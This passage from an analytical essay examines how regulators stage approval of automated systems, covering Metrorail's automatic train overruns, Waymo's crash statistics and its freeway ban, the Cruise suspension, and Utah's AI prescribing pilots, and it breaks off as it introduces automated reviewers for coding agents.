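WMATA replied on 13 May with schedules, procedures and a committee to analyse each overrun. It also reported that key parts of the correction to the 7000-series cars, which it had feared lost, had not been, and the commission dropped its demand for extra protection for track workers. On 20 May the commission concurred with automatic running on the Green and Yellow lines. The two lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of automatic running, compared with 40 on the Red Line. Lessons from the Red Line may have helped, as the commission's engineer thought, but the lines may have made different numbers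 of stops. Even if the numbers were the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve.

On 12 June the commission concurred with automatic driving on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, and three days later the whole system was using it. The concurrence had six conditions, according to WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025). One was a detailed technical analysis of overruns after at least 180 days of automatic running on every line, so the commission was relying partly on evidence that WMATA would collect after the approval.

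Starting with one line revealed a problem that the tests had missed and limited the number of trains affected. The later stages were much shorter. The Red Line ran automatically for nearly four months before the commission refused to extend the system, but the commission gave its concurrence for the remaining lines only 23 days after its concurrence for the Green and Yellow lines.

The approvals seem to have been provisional. WMATA applied for them with "temporary use" notices, and the commission wrote in its annual report that it expects WMATA to deal with the overruns before requesting concurrence for systemwide use. But automatic trains were already running on every line, so WMATA had less to gain from the final approval than from the earlier ones.

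### Overruns in 2026

The improvement on the Red Line did not extend to the whole system. From June 2025 to April 2026, Metrorail averaged 216 overruns a month, 199 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC (2026), which calls this "a sustained condition". In April 2025, WMATA had projected about 360 overruns a year in automatic mode. If that projection was for the whole system, the actual rate was more than six times as high.

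The commission's counts are hard to reconcile. It recorded 538 overruns from January to late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when people did most of the driving. An average of 216 a month would mean about 970 between mid-June and the end of October alone. Either overruns rose sharply over the winter or the commission changed how it counted them. Both sets of figures show a large increase over manual driving.

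Most of the overruns involve the 7000-series cars. These had run automatically very little before the systemwide launch, so WMATA and the commission had to learn how they behaved in passenger service, according to WMSC (2026). WMATA had by then identified several causes, including braking, software and track condition, so one correction is unlikely to solve the problem. WMSC (2026) reports that in May 2026 WMATA was extending a software update from 32 cars to 64 and said a complete solution would take time. The following month, commissioners said the software was helping but did not seem to prevent every overrun.

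Automatic trains overrun 199 times a month, or six or seven times a day across the system. Assuming that nearly all stops are now automatic, that is about one overrun in 5,800 stops, so more than 99.98% of stops do not end in an overrun. WMATA tends to describe this performance by the percentage, and the commission by the count.

WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) credits automatic driving with reducing the average trip from 25 minutes to 23.5 and the operating cost per mile from $13.25 to $12.38. Its main safety claim is that no train has passed a red signal in automatic mode since the systemwide launch.

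### Weighing overruns against red signals

Passing a red signal is usually much more dangerous than overrunning a platform, because the train may enter a section that another train is using. In April 2025 WMATA reported that no red signals had been passed on the Red Line in automatic mode and three had been passed on lines with people driving. This was weak evidence that automatic driving reduced the risk, because at the manual rate only about 0.6 would have been expected in the number of stops the automatic trains had made. They would probably have passed none even if automatic driving made no difference.

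The commission doubted that automatic driving could prevent many of these events. It examined all 42 since January 2021 and found that 23 involved maintenance vehicles or happened in rail yards, where Metrorail does not use automatic driving. Another 13 happened on the main line when automatic driving was unavailable. Automatic driving could have prevented only the remaining six.

Six such events in four years and four months is about 1.4 a year. At that rate, about one year in four would pass without one even with manual driving, so WMATA's year without one does not prove much by itself. A better argument is that automatic trains are designed to respond to the signalling without depending on an operator's attention, which should prevent most errors caused by a lapse of concentration.

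If the commission's figures are accurate, automatic driving has added about 205 station overruns a month, or roughly 2,500 a year, and should prevent one or two red signal overruns a year. That is about 1,800 station overruns added for each red signal overrun prevented. Considering only these two hazards, automatic driving is safer if passing a red signal is, on average, at least 1,800 times as dangerous as overrunning a platform. This is plausible, since nearly all station overruns are harmless and the protection system still keeps the trains apart. But neither WMATA nor the commission appears to have published such a comparison, and the result depends heavily on how often people are working just beyond a platform.

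If WMATA corrects the 7000-series cars, it can remove most of the extra overruns and keep automatic driving's protection against passing red signals. The commission therefore has good reason to let automatic driving continue while it presses for repairs, provided that the repairs happen.

The total number of red signals passed has not fallen. WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop-and-Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) counts 12 in 2025 and 11 in the first half of 2026. The commission calls the new rate statistically higher, but an increase at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. WMATA's figures imply that none of the 2026 events happened in automatic mode.

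Some of the remaining danger comes from degraded mode, which is used when a train stops receiving speed commands. The operator can then move the train at up to 15 mph, but must first get a controller's assurance that the track ahead is clear. An operator who switched to this mode without permission may have contributed to a red signal overrun near Huntington in March 2026. The commission then checked seven cases from two days in June and found one in which the operator had not asked for permission. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that operators sometimes skip a safeguard when automatic protection is missing.

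In April 2026, WMATA's board backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion to upgrade the Red Line, including barriers along the platforms. Trains could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033. They would have to stop in line with the barriers' doors, which RATP's trains on Line 1 did with an error rate of about one in 10,000. Washington's trains would need to stop more accurately than they do now, and the agency would need a way to handle missed stops with no operator aboard.

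## Waymo: removing the safety driver on the strength of crash statistics

Metrorail's operators are still in their cabs and can deal with a train that stops in the wrong place. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has removed the driver from cars that travel in ordinary traffic. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

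### Driving on an open road

Before automating the driver's job, RATP made it easier by putting doors between passengers and the track. Rio Tinto's trains run through country where few people go. Waymo can choose which streets its cars use, but it cannot keep pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers off them. It also cannot prove its software correct the way Line 14's engineers proved theirs, because its cars have to recognise people and objects.

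A car can stop more quickly than a train. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph, while a train braking at 1 metre per second squared needs about 90. A car can therefore respond to most hazards using its own sensors, without detectors beside the road. But stopping is less safe for a car, because signals hold back the trains behind a stationary train, while a car that stops in a freeway lane depends entirely on the drivers behind it paying attention.

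Waymo's case for removing the driver rests on testing, a safety case and crash rates. The crash rates came last, since nobody could measure them until driverless cars were on the road. Waymo says it checks each software version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations before deciding whether to release it. The safety case sets out why meeting those criteria makes the car safe enough. The crash record is then a check on whether the process worked. Waymo's public summary gives no numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how narrowly a version passed.

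The crash statistics therefore did not justify removing the first safety drivers. They have since become the main public argument for letting Waymo expand.

### California's three stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver since September 2014. It added permits for driverless testing and for public use in April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). Its April 2026 rules require companies to go through these three stages in order and submit a safety case. The table below combines the final rules for public use (California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*) with a January draft of the testing rules (California DMV, 2026).

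| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | What an ordinary car needs first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A test driver authorised by the company, ready to take over | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | DMV |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 miles of automatic driving with a safety driver | DMV |
| Commercial service | Nobody | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, and testing that satisfies the DMV that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" | DMV, then the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) if passengers pay |

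The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out, so the DMV has a lot of discretion. It may consult outside experts about a safety case but doesn't have to, whereas a French metro needs a report from an independent assessor. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has for years invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments, but it does not approve or comment on them. It can act on defects once the cars are on the road.

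Few companies get through all three stages. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies (down from a peak of 58) hold permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and only Waymo has a deployment permit.

A company also needs the DMV's approval before it extends its service to a new area or type of road, adds a vehicle model, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. New driving software is not among the seven changes that require this approval. A company in California could apparently rewrite much of its driving software without applying for an amended permit, whereas French metro operators must show the state a file on any software change that affects safety.

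The CPUC sets the conditions for charging fares, and its review can take longer than the DMV's. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. Waymo then asked the commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to accept an updated passenger safety plan for the expanded area. According to CPUC (2026), the commission received the request in January and a supplement in May, and approved it on 14 August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval.

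People still do some of the driver's work from a distance. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote worker, but it still drives itself. Under the 2026 rules, a company must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and its staff must be able to immobilise a car or have it moved. If officials declare an area closed, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

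The 2026 rules also increased the evidence collected after approval. According to an older overview from San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, permits required companies to report crashes to the DMV during testing but not in commercial service. Companies in commercial service now have to report collisions, total mileage and cars stranded in traffic. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

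### How much failure-free driving can prove

The 50,000-mile requirements sound substantial, but they provide little evidence about crashes that injure people. The rule applied earlier to Rio Tinto's trains shows why. Suppose that some kind of event happens at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of getting through n miles without one is

e^(−rn).

When rn is 3, this chance is about 5%. So if cars have driven n miles without the event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n per mile. The same calculation works with hours instead of miles.

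American drivers have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car has a rate below one per 100 million, its developer would need 300 million miles without a death. By the same calculation, showing a hazard rate below one in a billion hours, the strict end of the top safety band for railway signalling, would require 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous running by a single vehicle. Waymo's November 2026 fleet of 4,488 driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) would need 76 years of driving day and night.

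These distances are enough only if nothing goes wrong. One death raises the required distance from 300 million miles to about 474 million, and two deaths raise it to about 630 million. The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, which is doubtful for a company that keeps changing its software and moving into new cities.

For 50,000 miles, the upper bound is 60 events per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so completing one testing stage without an injury crash would only show that the cars were less than about 16 times as dangerous as human drivers. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would drive that far without an injury crash about 39% of the time. The minimum mileage helps expose frequent faults, and the DMV has to judge rarer ones from the safety case. Waymo's fleet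 now drives millions of miles a week and covers 50,000 in a few hours.

### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to provide substantial evidence about injuries. The company publishes its results and the underlying data, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police crash records and estimates of the total distance driven in the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, drivers do not report to the police.

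The comparison between Waymo and human drivers used the number of crashed vehicles instead of the number of crashes. If two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the human total, so both cars must be in the crash total. Counting that collision once would make human drivers look safer relative to Waymo than they are.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
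|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The totals include crashes that were other people's fault. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, where the baseline predicts about 1,023.

The correction for unreported crashes only moderately increases Waymo's measured advantage. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows 82% fewer crashes.

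Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes between vehicles, with 88 for Waymo and 169 expected from human drivers. These made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver may have hit a Waymo from behind, which the car can do little to prevent, though abrupt braking could contribute.

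The baseline covers all drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. That is the right comparison for estimating how Waymo affects a city's traffic safety, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo reports that a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this by comparing its cars with human-driven cars of recent model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims. There is no similar crash rate for sober drivers because nobody has a good estimate of how many miles they drive.

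Waymo also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, so the average could hide a recent version that was somewhat worse. Analysing each version separately would leave too few crashes per version for a precise result.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

The same record is much weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 in the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had had none, the result would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because human drivers would also have none about 7% of the time. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report deaths separately.

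It does include them in the category of serious injury or death, where its percentages imply about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected. Even with so few crashes, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the expected number is right, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

This makes a reduction in deaths likely, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction cause many serious injuries as well as deaths, and Waymo's software is not prone to any of them. The inference is weaker for dangers specific to automated cars, because a rare software fault could kill someone without first causing lesser injuries that would have given warning.

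### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result for injuries. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and in 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police.

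The second figure depended on judgement. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Of those, 64 involved Waymo's cars driving without anyone at the wheel.

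The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results are compatible because they cover different periods and IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Anyone quoting a single percentage should specify the kind of crash and the city.

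IIHS mainly criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. Nobody can calculate a company's crash rate unless it volunteers its mileage, which Waymo does but others do not. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". A company with a poor record could hide its crash rate by withholding its mileage.

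### Cruise loses its permits

IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, but could not calculate a crash rate. Cruise lost its permits because of one accident and what it told the regulator afterwards.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

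Pulling over is normally the right response to a collision, and California asks companies to describe how a car will, where practicable, move out of the traffic lanes after a failure. The manoeuvre was dangerous here because the car had not recognised that somebody was trapped under it. A human driver who had just hit a pedestrian would almost certainly have got out to look. Getting out to look, like a train driver noticing a buckled rail, is something nobody would think to list among the tasks of driving.

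The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video of the collision that ended before the car pulled over, but Cruise disputed this. The suspension returned Cruise to the first stage, in which it could test only with safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

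A regulator that gets most of its evidence from the company has to be able to trust that company, so one misleading account can matter more than many miles of good driving. The 2026 rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information, even if its cars have not become more dangerous.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Police1 reported that passengers could travel 45 miles on US 101 from San Francisco to San Jose's airport. Freeways normally have no pedestrians or junctions, but cars travel much faster on them, and a road crew can close a lane overnight.

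In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because a software problem could let them enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

After the corrections, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. From 11 November, the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and referred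 to "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action.

Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It nevertheless paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

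On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). According to Rivers, the recalls covered the company's entire driverless fleet.

The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways, where it saw the hazard, but let the company's service on city streets continue. The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so Waymo cannot gather driverless freeway miles in the state even through testing. The DMV could also have made Waymo put safety drivers back in its cars, much as Yokohama's operator did with its trains, or suspended any cars under an open recall of their driving system.

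### A good average and a rare failure

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes covers only surface streets, so the freeway ban does not contradict it. Waymo leaves freeways out because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison, so when the DMV imposed the ban, there was no published evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on freeways.

Even if the figure had included freeways, it would hardly have shown the problem. A car that enters a closure without hurting anyone doesn't add to the injury count, even if it nearly hits a road worker. When a rare situation does cause injuries, they also have little effect on the average. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, and that Waymo's risk of an injury crash there is 1,000 times its usual risk. In 271.3 million miles, Waymo would drive about 2,700 miles through closures and have about two extra injury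 crashes. Its total would rise from about 182 to 184, and the reduction would still be 82%.

Cars that share software can also fail together. If one Waymo misreads a closure sign, the next is likely to do the same, whereas a second human driver would probably read it correctly. This may be why three Waymos entered the closure near Burlingame. The formula for failure-free driving treats events as independent, so it can make a long record look more reassuring than it is. However, shared software also means that a good correction improves every car in the fleet.

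The DMV's decision seems reasonable because the same hazard had returned after a recall, and people work on foot in these closures. Waymo could object that human drivers enter closures too. Nobody appears to have measured how often they do, so the DMV had no human baseline. Waymo could also object that banning its cars sends passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often, but that comparison depends on results from city streets.

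To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV data showing how it has corrected the problems. The rules don't require a specific number of miles or tests. More ordinary driving would produce this evidence slowly, just as years of operation with intact wires in Yokohama didn't show what would happen when one broke. Waymo could instead stage closures on a test track, or drive through real ones with a safety driver aboard.

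The formula also works with closures in place of miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. The closures would have to differ in their signs, cones, lighting and layout, because driving up to the same one 3,000 times with the same software would provide little more evidence than doing it once.

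## Utah: an AI prescriber whose physician checks are reduced by count

Utah reduces physician supervision of an AI prescriber according to how many patients it has treated, whereas California counts test miles. On 5 October 2026 the health company Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which its AI diagnoses mild acne and issues new prescriptions for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of human review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

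Utah's earlier prescribing pilots only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic's AI has renewed common medications since January 2026, and Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medications.

| | Nolla Health | Doctronic, original contract | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe for it | Renew about 190 common medications | Renew psychiatric maintenance medications |
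| Physician approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physician reviews after issue | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Afterwards | Weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample |

In the first stage, a person can stop a mistake before it does harm, as in supervised running on a railway. In the second stage, the AI acts alone and a physician checks every decision later. A later check would not prevent a train from hitting a buffer, but it may work for a skin cream prescription.

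### The rules that Utah suspends

Utah normally allows only licensed people to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the profession also signs the agreement. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the main purpose as gathering evidence on whether the rule should change. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the Office may grant two extensions of a year each. Unlike a French prefect, who decides whether a metro may enter service, Utah decides only that a use is worth studying under supervision, and it does not endorse the product.

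Under Doctronic's contract, signed in October 2025, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against the company for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The contract also excuses the AI from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The relief covers only the drugs on an attached list, and all other laws still apply.

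Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. That is a good result, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is often a change since the original prescription that the patient doesn't mention.

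Outside clinicians review each proposal before the state signs. Companies may suggest their own safety benchmarks, but the Office and the licensing division must approve them. The Office says new proposals will also go to third-party evaluators, which would bring Utah somewhat closer to the French system of independent assessors.

### Reports, liability and ending a pilot

Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also include a random sample of cases and any harm it learns of. The reports can therefore miss harm, because a patient who goes to hospital with a bad reaction may never tell the company. The Office is required by law to audit companies while their agreements are in force.

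The agreements do not prevent patients from suing, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state appears to have drawn on this experience in its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which forbids such disclaimers and requires the company to submit its terms to the state before launch.

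Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI. The Office assures the public that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". But under Doctronic's contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A patient could still sue that physician, but the state has given up one of its usual means of discipline. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

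Either the state or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The contract specifies no number of errors or injuries that would end the pilot automatically, so officials would have to decide how much harm was too much after it had happened. The time limit provides some protection, because the relief expires and the ordinary rules return if the state does nothing.

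### What 100 and 500 patients can show

If physicians find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, by the rule applied to Waymo's mileage. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit on the rate falls to about 0.6%.

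An AI that made a serious error in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. The first stage therefore exposes only frequent errors. Most of the evidence comes from the second stage, when patients already have their prescriptions.

These limits assume that the physician notices every serious error. If the physician missed half of them, finding none in 100 cases would show only that the true rate of serious errors was below about 6%. The state could measure the physician's miss rate by slipping a few deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue during the first stage, when nothing reaches a pharmacy without approval.

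A small count can also miss unusual patients. If one patient in 500 had another skin disease that looked like acne, there would be an 82% chance that none of the first 100 had it. Testing the system on prepared cases of such diseases would be much faster than waiting for real ones, just as disconnecting a wire exposed the fault in Yokohama's trains. Outside testers have tried to misuse Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

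The Office's general account of its pilots gives no reason for choosing 100 or 500, and Doctronic's contract gives none for 250 or 1,000. All four numbers are round, which suggests that they were chosen based on what seemed practical.

The state has since tightened Doctronic's first threshold. Originally, 250 cases across all drugs would have been enough, an average of little more than one per drug on the list, so physicians could have checked hundreds of renewals of blood pressure tablets and hardly any of blood thinners. Now each group of medications needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the Office must still approve the move. Rarely requested drugs will stay under full review for longer, which seems right because the AI has less of a record with them.

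Another gap in Doctronic's contract is that it doesn't restart the count when the software changes. The company plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its guidelines regularly. The first 250 cases might therefore provide little evidence about the version that handles the thousandth.

The final stage provides little protection for individual patients. If physicians check a random 5% of renewals, they will see only about one in 20 of the AI's errors. A large enough sample can still reveal a rise in the error rate.

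### Agreement with a physician as the pass mark

Doctronic's original contract lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of these measures. The Office now says that a tool must normally reach a numerical agreement rate before review becomes lighter, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance".

The Utah Department of Commerce has published explicit thresholds for Legion's pilot. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first stage about one time in eight but almost certainly fail the second.

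In an agreement rate, four cases in which the AI was too cautious would count the same as four in which it renewed a dangerous combination of drugs. Utah partly corrects for this in Doctronic's pilot, where the company rates the risk of each disagreement on a published scale. The status report put the worst disagreements at "minor-to-moderate risk" and recorded no serious safety incidents.

A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also agree without much thought, as Rio Tinto's supervisor may have done with the override. Having physicians decide before they see the AI's answer would remove this bias, though it would take them longer.

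Doctronic's early results, published in May, were favourable. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, and that physicians mostly agreed with its recommendations. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review.

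The American College of Physicians (2026) objected in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. The criticism is fair, because data collected while a physician approves every renewal can show how often the AI and the physician differ, but not what happens to patients when nobody corrects the AI.

### A short drug list in place of a long trial

Utah's best argument for such small numbers is that the state limits the harm an error can do. The Office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would cause greater harm that is harder to undo.

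A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let h be the harm from one serious error and H the most harm per patient, on average, that a regulator will accept. The error rate must then be below H/h. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about

n = 3h/H

cases without a serious error. If an error with a blood thinner does 100 times as much harm as an error with an acne cream, it needs 100 times as many cases. A regulator satisfied by 100 acne patients should want 10,000 for the blood thinner.

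Reversibility matters most in the second stage. If a physician finds a week later that a cream was wrong, the patient can stop using it and the skin will usually recover, but that is too late to help a patient who has already had a serious bleed. Even a mild cream can do indirect harm if the rash is something more serious and the patient waits for the cream to work.

This argument can justify Nolla's lower count even though Nolla's AI has the harder job of making a diagnosis. Doctronic's AI starts from a decision that a clinician has already made.

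The argument for prescribing without full health records is weaker for Doctronic. The state says the company's drug list excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and argues in its May memo that full records therefore matter less. But the state also writes in the memo that kidney tests are relevant for metformin and liver tests for statins, and the original list includes both drug types. The Office concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment.

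A drug list can also be wrong. Clinical experts reviewed Doctronic's list before launch and removed several risky medications, but left in flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards later raised concerns about this class of drug, and the state removed flecainide. The state also proposed screening questions before every refill and a physician visit after about 90 days for three drugs that affect clotting. Limiting the AI to fewer drugs reduces how much evidence is needed, but someone still has to show that the remaining drugs are as low-risk as they seem.

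### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted the board and argued that patients who keep refilling a prescription without being assessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

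The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They said the AI had to prove consistently safe before each new phase, and that they could change or cancel the pilot. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

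The physician's approval is a good reason not to suspend the first phase. It doesn't resolve the board's concern about the later phases, because the pilot is meant to test whether that approval can be removed. The state relies on benchmarks for those phases, but Doctronic's original contract set no pass marks.

In its proposal, Doctronic also defends the system by arguing that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The state agrees in its memo that covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with limited review, and notes that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. If doctors' review is often this limited, the human baseline may be low. But the state acknowledges that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so nobody can yet say whether the AI meets that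 baseline.

Waiting can also harm patients. By one estimate in the memo, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them may stop taking a medicine they need because they can't get it renewed. The pilot could prevent more harm than it causes. But about three months after launch, the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

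The board has gained some influence since its letter. It now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals, and the state has invited the board to review pilot data. The board's role is still advisory, so the licensing division can approve a pilot over its objections.

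## Coding agents: replacing the user's approval with an automated reviewer

Users of coding agents have had a job similar to that of the physicians in the first stage of Utah's pilots. They do it far more often, because an agent that writes and tests software can stop for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. In 2026, three companies handed most of these approvals to an automated reviewer, a second AI model that permits or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic introduced auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent, Codex, in April, and Amazon added "Approve for me" to Kiro in November.

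Unlike most of the railways, Anthropic also measured how well people did the job it wanted to automate, and found that they did it very badly.

### What an approval prompt asks

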